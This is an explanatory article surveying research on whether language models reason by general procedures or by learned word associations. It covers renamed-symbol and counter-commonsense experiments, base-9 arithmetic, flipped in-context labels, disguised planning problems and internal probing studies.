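# Do Language Models Learn Procedures or Token Associations?

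## What is the difference between learning a procedure and learning associations?

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by continuing text. They answer many questions that seem to require reasoning, and researchers disagree about how. Some think a model relies on learned links between words, so it goes wrong when a question departs from the usual pattern. Others think it learns general procedures during training that work whatever the words mean.

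### What a language model learns from

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units whose connections carry adjustable numbers, the weights. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1))

A good model gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". In the main phase of training, developers run the network over trillions of words of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The model writes by adding a probable token to the text and predicting again.

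Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", an attention head can bring information about "class" to the position of "it".

After this first phase, the model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and on human rankings of its own replies. Reasoning models go through one more stage, usually reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which they learn to write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

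Training a model to predict tokens doesn't determine whether it learns procedures or associations. A network can get better at predicting the end of "1234+4321=" by storing sums or by learning to add, and the training objective rewards both. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey by two philosophers, uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that because developers train a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. This argument leaves out the later training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does.

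### Associations, heuristics, procedures and memorized answers

A token association is a learned tendency for some words to make others likely, whether or not the link holds in the case at hand. For example, "Curiosity killed the" makes "cat" likely. A memorized answer is narrower because it is a stored response to one particular input.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that is usually right but fails in some unusual cases. "Make the verb agree with the nearest noun" works for most English sentences but fails on "The keys to the cabinet are here". A procedure, or algorithm, such as column addition with carrying, is a sequence of operations that gives the right result for every input of a given kind, whatever the inputs are called.

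The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes the contrast more precise in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021). He calls a computational step content-specific if it is reliable only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. An image classifier that maps certain pixel patterns to the label "train" works because those patterns tend to come from pictures of trains, and that mapping doesn't help the network classify a cherry. The inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" is different because the same step works for any animal and any name. "Sparrow" and "Abe" keep their meanings throughout, so a procedure can operate on meaningful symbols as long as it treats them all alike.

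One network can hold several of these at once. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong sums. By the end of training, the model reproduced the wrong sums almost perfectly, including 3012+2473=7143 (the true sum is 5485), and still added new pairs of numbers correctly. Earlier, around step 4,000, it gave the true answers even to the corrupted problems, though it had never seen those answers. It switched to the wrong ones only after about step 5,000.

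Du and colleagues then looked at the finished model's intermediate layers, reading off the first digit that each layer favoured. On the corrupted problems, one middle layer favoured the true first digit about half the time and the memorized one about a tenth of the time. One layer later the memorized digit had won almost everywhere. So the network went on computing the right answer on its way to the wrong one. (Whether its way of adding deserves the name "procedure" is a separate matter, since Du and colleagues trace the memorized sums to slight shifts in neurons that work as heuristics.)

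A larger model shows a similar mixture. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) identified the parts of a language model's weights that respond most to passages it can recite word for word, and removed them. Recitation fell sharply. Arithmetic and factual recall also got worse, while logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text held up. It is a little surprising that arithmetic suffered along with recall, since it is most people's first example of a procedure. The result shows that the surviving logical reasoning does not depend on the weights that recitation needs, but it does not show that this reasoning follows rules.

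### The aunt example

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, use family relations to pull the two accounts apart. Suppose a model reads that Lisa is Alice's sister and that Alice is Bob's mother, together with this rule:

∀x, y, z: sisterOf(x, y) ∧ motherOf(y, z) → auntOf(x, z)

The sister of any person's mother is that person's aunt. The model correctly concludes that Lisa is Bob's aunt.

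A model that follows the rule gets there in three steps:

1. It finds a fact of the form sisterOf(x, y), which sets x to Lisa and y to Alice.
2. It looks for a fact in which Alice is somebody's mother, which sets z to Bob.
3. It outputs auntOf(Lisa, Bob).

A model that relies on association can reach the same answer without doing any of this. "Sister", "mother" and "aunt" appear together in many texts, so the first two words make the third likely, and Lisa and Bob are the names left over. The model never checks that the Alice in one fact is the Alice in the other. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model followed the procedure or relied on association.

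The same three steps work when the relations are renamed. If Lisa stands in relation r1 to Alice, Alice stands in relation r2 to Bob, and the rule is that r1 followed by r2 gives r3, the steps yield r3(Lisa, Bob). Associations provide almost no help here, because "r1" and "r2" have not appeared with "r3" in training.

We can instead keep the familiar words and reverse the rule, so that if x is y's sister and y is z's mother, then z is the aunt of x. Following the rule now makes Bob Lisa's aunt. A task like this, whose stated rules contradict what is normally true, is called a counter-commonsense task. A model that relies only on associations should end up guessing when the words are renamed, because its associations no longer help. When the rule is reversed, the same model should make predictable errors, because its associations favor the answer that is normally true.

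### Five tests, and what each can miss

If a model follows a procedure, its answers should stay correct when the names in a problem change and when the input gets longer. An answer should change when a relevant fact changes, but not when someone adds an irrelevant one. The model's internal steps should also match the steps of the procedure. Researchers use all five tests, and none is decisive alone.

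Renaming has the clearest logic. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even moderately sized models solve 60–70% of standard problems in BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. When the actions get unrelated names, the performance of models trained only to follow instructions drops almost to zero, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 maintain theirs. But a model could still succeed without learning the procedure, by working out from context what the strange names stand for and then using what it already associates with stacking blocks. A heuristic can also survive renaming, since "agree with the nearest noun" applies just as well to invented nouns. Failure is also ambiguous, because Tang and colleagues noticed that models struggled with random strings such as "lnqgv" in place of "r1", which suggests that some of the difficulty is in reading the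 symbols rather than reasoning with them.

One way to test whether a model responds to a relevant fact is to keep "Lisa is Alice's sister" but change "Alice is Bob's mother" to "Carol is Bob's mother". The relation words stay the same, but the facts no longer make Lisa Bob's aunt. The two versions form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one small fact that changes the right answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar test that edited the numbers in problems posed in several languages. Without a new chain of thought, models still gave the answer to the original problem in about 30% of cases. When they could write one, the share fell, to below 20% in most languages for a model with 32 billion weights. The paper infers that models mostly recompute and partly remember. That seems fair, but a model can abandon the old answer without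 using a sound method to reach the new one. For example, the heuristic "say *aunt* if the two facts share a name" handles the Carol case correctly but fails on "Lisa is Alice's sister, Dana is Alice's mother", where the facts share Alice but don't make Lisa anyone's aunt.

A model that has learned the procedure should give the same answer when a problem is reworded or includes an irrelevant fact, such as that Lisa lives next door to Carol. In the same multilingual experiments, models solved more than 70% of reworded problems even without a new chain of thought, though this generous measure counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites earlier findings that small changes of format can shift accuracy drastically. A model can easily pass this test using an association, because a link from "sister" and "mother" to "aunt" is unaffected by a fact about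 Lisa's neighbours. A model that fails may still have the procedure. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, which can suffer for reasons unrelated to that ability.

Success on longer problems is stronger evidence that a model has learned a procedure. A procedure for family relations should extend to the sister of a grandmother, and on to longer chains. The best experiments control what the model has seen, because nobody can be sure that a longer case is new to a model trained on trillions of words. Millière and Buckner describe models that trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side, and that still made the verb agree when many words came between them. They also describe transformers that put known words into familiar structures almost perfectly but failed almost completely on structures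 more deeply nested than those in training. Later work traced part of this failure to quirks in the test's notation, and performance improved once those were removed, so the result is weaker evidence against rules than it first seemed. A transformer also does a limited amount of computation before each token, so a problem with many sequential steps can exceed its capacity unless it writes the steps down. Failing such a problem doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the procedure, just as people who know how to multiply can fail to multiply twelve-digit numbers in their heads.

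In the last test, researchers examine the model's internal state. They train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to identify some fact from that state. In the aunt example, the probe might try to identify Alice, the person who connects Lisa to Bob. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers also change the internal state. In activation patching, they replace part of it, for instance with the state from another input, and check whether the answer changes.

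An intermediate step can be present in a model and causally affect its answer even when no rule would give that answer. Du and colleagues trained a second small model on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen. Erasing Drew from the internal state damaged the correct answers, as one would expect of step-by-step reasoning. It also damaged wrong answers that the model had memorized, which did not need to pass through Drew. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on move lists from the board game Othello, is a related case. Researchers could read the board from its internal state, and when they flipped a square there, its predicted moves changed to fit. Later studies, which Millière and Buckner also discuss, found no single consistent algorithm behind this, only a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting heuristics.

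### Who holds which position

The best-known sceptical argument comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and their colleagues. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings but training text contains only the forms, so a model that learns from it has no access to meaning and no intention to communicate. When its output seems coherent, readers are supplying the coherence, because people automatically interpret sentences in a language they know. On this view, a model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together forms it has observed "according to probabilistic information about how they combine". As evidence, they cite experiments in which removing misleading cues from test questions exposed a lack of understanding.

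Bender still holds that language models manipulate only form, a view she repeated in an El País interview, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) describes these products as probabilistic automation, fundamentally different from human cognition.

Most of this argument is about meaning, but a system can follow a procedure without access to meaning. A pocket calculator adds by a procedure, though it has no access to the meaning of "7". Every premise about form could be true of a model that applies the aunt rule flawlessly. Only the claim about mechanism is relevant here, and experiments have to settle whether the stitching follows probabilities of combination and nothing more general.

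Tang and colleagues hypothesize that models reason mainly through the learned meanings of words, because models do worse with symbols and with counter-commonsense rules. This hypothesis is closer to the parrot view than it may sound, since by "semantics" they mean learned connections among tokens, which chain together into something that resembles logic. *The Riddle Riddle* and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) both cite a finding consistent with this hypothesis, that models that learn "A is B" in training often fail to infer "B is A". The finding is good evidence about how models store facts, but weaker evidence about the aunt example, where the facts are in the question itself.

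Other researchers think that models learn real algorithms. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner treat as a leading case, trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which may take its own from a third. The model relied on shallow heuristics at first, but eventually learned a mechanism that traces the chain back whatever the variables and values are. This shows that a transformer can learn a procedure from examples, though a model trained on purpose-made programs is quite different from a chatbot trained on the internet. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* makes a bolder claim about language models themselves, that reasoning models build abstract representations of a problem while they work on it.

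A growing body of work takes a mixed view. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that the more the training sequences overlap and link up in a particular way, the more a model reasons in steps, and that it falls back on statistical patterns where the next step is ambiguous. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 46 models with two groups of people on everyday situations and found similar patterns of answers. The models contained both abstract and content-sensitive representations, and the content-sensitive ones produced the human-like answers. If that is right, relying on associations does not distinguish models from people, at least in everyday reasoning. Shea had already argued that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation.

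Millière and Buckner's survey shows how far the dispute has moved since 2021. Language models demonstrably produce text that is absent from their training data, so there is little need to argue over whether they are giant tables of stored replies. Serious sceptics now argue that models interpolate, meaning that they succeed on cases close enough to their training examples and become unreliable further out. Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "reasoning". Under a demanding definition, a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, which requires something like beliefs. Millière and Buckner find the case that language models meet this definition tenuous. A more modest definition requires only that general, structure-sensitive procedures guide the steps, and they find increasingly suggestive evidence that models can meet it "in principle, if not in practice". They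 also cite evidence that a language model can form a general circuit (a set of internal components that together produce a behaviour) for syllogisms, and that its knowledge of the world can override that circuit when the logical conclusion is hard to believe.

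## What happens when the familiar meaning is taken out of a reasoning task?

The aunt example comes from the classic experiment supporting the association view. Tang and colleagues asked models to reason about family trees, then replaced or shuffled the family words while keeping the logic the same.

### Family trees without family words

Each tree describes an invented family of 26 people. For each one, the model read a few dozen facts about who is whose parent and who is male or female, and rules defining 28 other relations, from father to a cousin's daughter. It then had to say whether a statement such as "Lisa is Bob's aunt" was true. Half of the statements were false, so guessing scores 50%, while a simple logic program scores 100%.

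Tang and colleagues compared four versions of this task:

- The relations keep their ordinary names, and the prompt includes the rules.
- The relations keep their ordinary names, but the rules are missing.
- The relations become symbols such as r1 and r2. (The people keep their names, since renaming them too made little difference.)
- The family words trade places, which makes the task counter-commonsense. "Brother" now stands for parent, "sister" for mother and "male" for female.

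In the last version, the rule that a female parent is a mother turns into this:

brotherOf(x, y) ∧ male(x) → sisterOf(x, y)

The scores below are for prompts that contained a few worked examples with the reasoning written out.

| Version | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words, with rules | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary words, no rules | 70.1% | 90.4% |
| Symbols | 53.7% | 67.6% |
| Counter-commonsense | 48.9% | 73.4% |

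The 90.4% is better evidence for the association view than the 22-point drop from words to symbols, which gets most of the attention. Including the rules in the prompt didn't measurably improve GPT-4's accuracy, so a right answer in the ordinary version doesn't show that the model applied them. It could draw on what it already knew, such as what an aunt is. When the relations are called r1 and r2, that knowledge is useless, so the model has to work from the stated rules, and its accuracy falls.

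Giving ChatGPT the rules could lower its accuracy. On one tree, with only the relevant facts in the prompt, it scored 78.2% without rules and 72.7% with them. In one case, Emilia is Alina's parent, Alina is Lea's parent, and the question is whether Lea is Emilia's granddaughter. ChatGPT said yes without the rule, but when given the rule, it repeated both facts correctly and then denied that Emilia was the parent of Lea's parent.

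This is good evidence that the models took their rules from memory rather than from the prompt, but much weaker evidence that they had no rules. Tang and colleagues made the false statements by replacing a person in true ones with a random person, so "aunt" is as strongly associated with "parent" and "female" in the false statements as in the true ones. Some false statements are easy to catch, for instance when the supposed aunt is male. But it is hard to see how GPT-4 could reach 90% by word association alone, without tracing who is whose parent through several facts.

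### Other explanations for the drop

In Tang and colleagues' results, GPT-4 scores higher on the counter-commonsense version (73.4%) than on symbols (67.6%), although they write that models do worse on that version than even on symbols. Their claim holds for ChatGPT. It also holds for GPT-4 on a different task, in which the model has to work out the rule from the facts, but only by one rule out of 28 (17.8% against 21.4%).

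A model that relied mainly on associations should have done worse with the shuffled words than with the symbols. GPT-4 did better with the shuffled words and scored well above chance on them, so it was probably applying the strange rules in a fair share of cases. Perhaps it did better because familiar words, whatever they stand for, are easier to keep apart than thirty numbered labels.

A second dataset, ProofWriter, supports the same conclusion. Its rules are arbitrary, for example that the squirrel needs the bear if the bear is round and likes the squirrel. Replacing the words with symbols did not lower ChatGPT's accuracy. On one-step problems it scored 69.0% with words and 69.1% with symbols, and on five-step problems 51.4% and 52.8%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it scored about 4 to 8 points higher with symbols.

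Tang and colleagues explain that these words carry no useful common sense, so nothing is lost by removing them. That fits the association view. The result may also reflect which words they replaced. In ProofWriter they renamed only the animals and their properties, leaving "likes" and "needs" alone, and renaming the people in the family trees had made little difference either. Neither explanation accounts for the 69%, since no model has learned from its training text how round bears treat squirrels. ChatGPT seems to have followed one-step rules some of the time, but by five steps it was close to guessing, which one would not expect from a reliable procedure.

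Several details of the family-tree experiment also make its main gap hard to interpret:

- **Notation.** Tang and colleagues used whichever notation suited each version best, so the ordinary version was in English and the symbol version in logical formulas. On one tree, with no worked examples, ChatGPT lost 20 points to symbols when both versions were in English (69.3% to 49.0%) but only 9 when both were in formulas (61.4% to 52.6%).
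- **Prompting.** GPT-4's gap was 10 points when it answered directly (79.2% against 68.8%) and more than twice that with worked examples, which helped with words but not with symbols. ChatGPT had written those examples and nobody had filtered out the mistakes. One of the printed ones swaps parent and child and still arrives at the right answer.
- **Searching.** When ChatGPT had to work out rules from facts, it found about 7% of them. When the prompt contained only the relevant facts, it found 68%. The starting score matches the symbol version, so much of what looked like an inability to generalize over symbols was trouble with finding the right facts in a long list.

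When relations were named with random strings, ChatGPT often treated the strings as misspelled words and made up meanings for them. It took "atis" to mean "artist", and it rejected a statement about "icers", reasoning that the person was not an ice skater. In a way this is the most vivid support for Tang and colleagues, because the model supplied word meanings where there were none. But it also means that the model was no longer working on the problem they had set. The score was only slightly lower with random strings than with labels like r1 (55.5% against 57.2%), but both scores were so near chance that there was little room for a larger drop.

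### A sum that reads as a question

Taking meaning away is one test. Another is to put a misleading meaning in its place. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, gave models a code in which words stand for digits and signs, followed by an addition written in that code. One of the sums was 34825 + 6071:

| what | is | the | capital | of | France | , | answer | in | one | word |
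|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | + | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 | = |

The right answer is 40896, or "is answer the studio ," in the code, where "studio" stands for 9. The prompt states that this is a calculation and includes the whole code, so the model only has to translate and add.

De Leeuw and colleagues posed the same five sums in codes with more and more meaning, ten times each, and counted the correct totals:

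| The coded sum looks like | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | 94% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Unconnected words | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| A statement | 82% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| A request for a long answer | 60% | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 40% | 88% | 94% |

The top row shows the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found. When the digits became random strings, all four models still got nearly everything right, so strange names alone did little harm. Accuracy fell when the names had meaning, as the association account predicts. R1 sometimes answered the question instead of the sum (10% of the time in the last row) or reached no answer (16%). GPT-4o always attempted the sum, but in the last row it got most of them wrong.

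There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, it rests on only five sums, and repeating each one ten times gives less evidence than testing fifty different sums. A model that always got the same three sums right and the other two wrong would score exactly 60%. Second, GPT-4o and R1, which come from different companies, have identical accuracies in four of the five rows, and De Leeuw and colleagues do not explain why. This may be a coincidence, which is more plausible with so few sums, or an error in the table.

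The wording is also a problem, because GPT-4o works through a task in its visible answer, and a sentence containing "answer in one word" may have led it to skip that work. De Leeuw and colleagues concede that such phrases could be testing something other than how the model handles symbols.

They conclude that language models have no genuine capacity to reason. The two right-hand columns don't support such a broad conclusion, because the scores of V3 and o1 barely dropped. The split also doesn't follow model type, since o1 and R1 are reasoning models while V3 and GPT-4o are not. If the scores are right, the experiment shows that a model can be able to decode and to add, yet do the two together less well when the code spells out something else.

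### Flipped labels

Older work suggests that how strongly familiar meaning influences a model's answers depends on the model. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. A typical prompt contained film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", then a new review to label. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the examples, so that every glowing review was labelled "negative".

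Scoring still used the true labels, so a low score means that the model followed the flipped labels in the examples. A model that normally gets 90% right would stay at 90% if it ignored the examples, fall to near 50% if it were merely confused, and fall to 10% if it followed the flip perfectly. Averaged over several classification tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of small models hardly changed, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

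Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. So the larger models could do the task without relying on what a label means, and could also go against that meaning, even though they presumably had stronger associations to overcome.

Training mattered as well as size. PaLM, a Google model, scored as low as 31% on flipped labels, but the versions that Google had further trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance. The same extra training made the models better at using "foo" and "bar" as labels. It apparently improved their ability to learn new labels and also made them rely more on the usual meanings of familiar ones, and the second effect was stronger when the two conflicted.

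Later work complicates the claim about small models without overturning it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate, so those models were not ignoring the examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. An 8-billion-weight Llama model labelled film reviews with 92.5% accuracy after correct examples and 47.4% after flipped ones. That is confusion rather than reversal. (The paper's headline result, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite.)

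These results rule out the simplest version of the association account, in which a word's usual meaning always determines the answer. They don't show a model carrying out a procedure of several steps, because a model can follow a flip by judging the review as usual and then saying the opposite.

### The family-tree test on newer models

Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, comes closest to repeating the family-tree experiment with current models. He wrote 500 small kinship problems in two forms. In the first form of one problem, Ben is Eric's parent, Julia is Ben's sibling and Julia is female, and the model has to identify Julia's relation to Eric. The second form defines "nuk(x,y)" as "x is a parent of y" and "wug(x,y)" as "x and y are siblings", then lists nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). The answer is "aunt" in both forms. Unlike r1 and r2, these nonsense words come with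 definitions in plain English, so a model can translate them back.

Pashby ran the models first with no visible reasoning and then with an allowance of 512 tokens to reason in.

| Model | Ordinary words, no reasoning | Nonsense words, no reasoning | Ordinary words, 512 tokens | Nonsense words, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
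| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Without reasoning, every model did better with ordinary words than with nonsense words. In one problem, Adam is married to Kevin, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is what Adam is to Iris. All four models answered "son-in-law" in the ordinary version. In the nonsense version, three said "husband", which is what Adam is to Kevin. When the models could reason first, the gap nearly vanished in the three smaller ones, mostly because they improved on the nonsense words. Limiting the reasoning to 32 tokens made things worse, possibly because it cut the models off mid-reasoning.

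The gap is real, but its cause is less clear. The definitions make the nonsense prompts longer, and the facts can come in a different order. Some of the errors also involve vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer outside the accepted list of kinship terms in 247 of the 500 nonsense problems, compared with 106 of the ordinary ones. In a follow-up with harder problems, Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 35.6 points, which shrank to 4.0 when the prompt listed the fifteen permitted answers. Once it had the list, Qwen3.8-27B actually did better with the nonsense words. A list of English answers doesn't show how to combine "nuk" and "wug", so at least part of the gap probably comes from difficulty finding the right word for the final answer.

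Pashby claims only that the models' success depends on how a problem is presented. A model might well translate "nuk" into "parent" and then apply a general procedure, making its mistakes in the translation. He tried to test this by telling the models not to translate, but they translated anyway.

### Planning with renamed actions

Planning puzzles allow a stricter test, because a program can check every step of a plan. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms of the block-stacking puzzle BlocksWorld a few at a time. Renaming did not change the number of moves in the best plan, but the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when every term had a new name. The model never refused, but it produced more badly formed moves and more moves that the rules don't allow in the current position.

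Even reasoning models, which cope better with renaming, can lose much of their accuracy. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, QwQ-32B fell from 96% on ordinary BlocksWorld to 35% when "pick up" became "attack" and the other terms changed in the same way. Across fifteen sets of names, accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It was lowest when the new words made sense together, such as terms from gardening or court proceedings, and higher when they were unrelated. This agrees with De Leeuw and colleagues that a coherent wrong meaning is worse than no meaning.

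When random strings replaced the familiar words in a BlocksWorld puzzle, QwQ-32B identified the puzzle, translated the strings back and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Its training data probably included a version with random strings. A model can therefore score well on renamed problems by recalling a renamed version from training.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight planning domains to guard against this. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks. In the disguised version, they replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string.

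| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234 problems, whatever names were used. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three of that when the problems contained no meaningful words. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model relies mainly on the learned meanings of words.

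Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning to see whether it had recognized the domains behind the random strings. It often identified four of them from their structure but never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, its score should have dropped much more on the four it didn't recognize. According to the published scores, it solved seven fewer problems in each group. It wrote far more reasoning on the disguised problems, so familiar names still shorten its reasoning.

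### Rules that contradict what the model knows

Renaming removes familiar cues without contradicting what a model knows. Newer tests of rules that do conflict with a model's knowledge are rarer, and their results are less favorable to the models. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) redefined the symbols of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Normally AB means "A and B", A+B means "A or B" and A′ means "not A". One question stated that AB now means A+B and asked for the simplest form of AB + A′B. Under the new definition this is "A or B or not A or B", which is always true, so the answer is 1. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct under the usual definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition.

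Claude and GPT each scored 85.7% on the redefinition questions overall, or six out of seven, and Gemini scored 71.4%, or five out of seven. With so few questions, the experiment can show that the error happens but not how often. One of the failures is also debatable. The prompt described a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. Claude rejected that description and used the standard definition, in which the gate gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. A careful engineer might also have taken the prompt for a mistake.

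*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) isolates the problem better with modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Modal logic has several systems, and a formula can be valid in one but not in another. For example, "whatever is necessary is true" holds in system T but not in the weaker system K. The paper pairs questions that contain the same formula under different stated rules, so a model that ignores the rules gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong.

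When the models answered directly, four of the five scored between 2.5% and 25%, below the 50% that a strategy could get by using only the stated rules and ignoring the formula. The fifth, a Claude Sonnet model, scored 65%. Changing the rules often left the models' answers unchanged. When the prompt stated no rules, their answers fit familiar systems such as K or T, but these defaults did not reliably predict their mistakes when the prompt did state rules. Falling back on a familiar logic therefore does not fully explain the mistakes. Switching on reasoning, with the same prompts, raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 4.4% to 88.1%.

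## What happens when a familiar problem is changed slightly?

Researchers also test the two accounts by altering a problem that is common in training text. They keep the vocabulary but change the problem so that the usual answer is wrong or the usual convention no longer holds, then compare a model's scores on the two versions. As with the reversed aunt rule, a model that relies on associations should often give the answer that was right before the change.

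### A river crossing with nothing to keep apart

In a well-known riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one other thing. Without the farmer there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings:

1. Take the goat over.
2. Row back alone.
3. Take the wolf over.
4. Bring the goat back.
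5. Take the cabbage over.
6. Row back alone.
7. Take the goat over again.

Now suppose that the farmer has a horse, a goat and a cow, which are harmless to one another, and the question asks for the fewest crossings. Each animal needs one trip over and the farmer rows back twice, so the answer is five. A model that works out the shortest plan should find this easier than the original, because any of the animals can be left together. If the model recalls the riddle instead, it will probably say seven and have the farmer bring the goat back unnecessarily. That extra trip is better evidence of recall than the wrong total, which could also come from a counting mistake.

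The altered riddle has to be worded carefully, though. If the question is only how the farmer gets the animals across, the seven-step plan is wasteful but correct. If the riddle still has the wolf and the goat but leaves out the sentence about eating, a sensible reader might separate them anyway.

### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made this kind of comparison on 11 tasks. They describe a task as a function that depends on the conditions in which someone poses it:

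f_w: X → Y

Here X is the set of problems, Y is the set of answers and w is the "world", meaning the background conventions. In the default world, people write numbers in base 10 and the programming language Python counts the items in a list from 0. In a counterfactual world, one convention, identified in the prompt, is different.

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. Take 35 + 47:

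1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 7 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 3 + 4 + 1 is eight, which is too small to carry. Write 8.

In base 9, 35 + 47 is 83, whereas in ordinary base 10 it is 82. The base-9 numbers 35 and 47 are 32 and 43 in base 10. They add up to 75, which is eight nines and three, or 83 in base 9.

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. They also checked that it understood each base by asking for the number that comes after a given one.

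| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, no request to reason | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Sums, step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Sums, step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, so misunderstanding the base explains only some of its errors. The other models' accuracy fell further. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 went from 99.0% in base 10 to 9.8% in base 9, and Claude went from 98.7% to 0.9%. Claude also failed about half of the counting questions, so its score is harder to interpret.

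GPT-4 lost accuracy on the other tasks too, by very different amounts. These are some of its scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule is inverted | 100% | 61.0% |
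| Decide whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Work out what a program does | Lists count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Locate objects from compass directions | Every direction is reversed | 98.0% | 9.0% |

The chess result is the worst of these when compared with guessing, which would score 50% because half of the openings were legal. GPT-4 always identified where the swapped pieces stood, but it could hardly use that information to judge whether an opening was legal. The compass result did not hold for every model. The score of PaLM-2, a Google model that was weaker on most of the tasks, rose from 84% to 91% when every direction was reversed.

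### What a score in the middle means

These scores come from 2023 models and are out of date, but they are still hard to interpret. GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 38.6% without examples to 88.4% with 16. Stored base-10 sums cannot explain the higher score, but if GPT-4 had a fully general procedure for addition, it is hard to see why it needed examples to do well.

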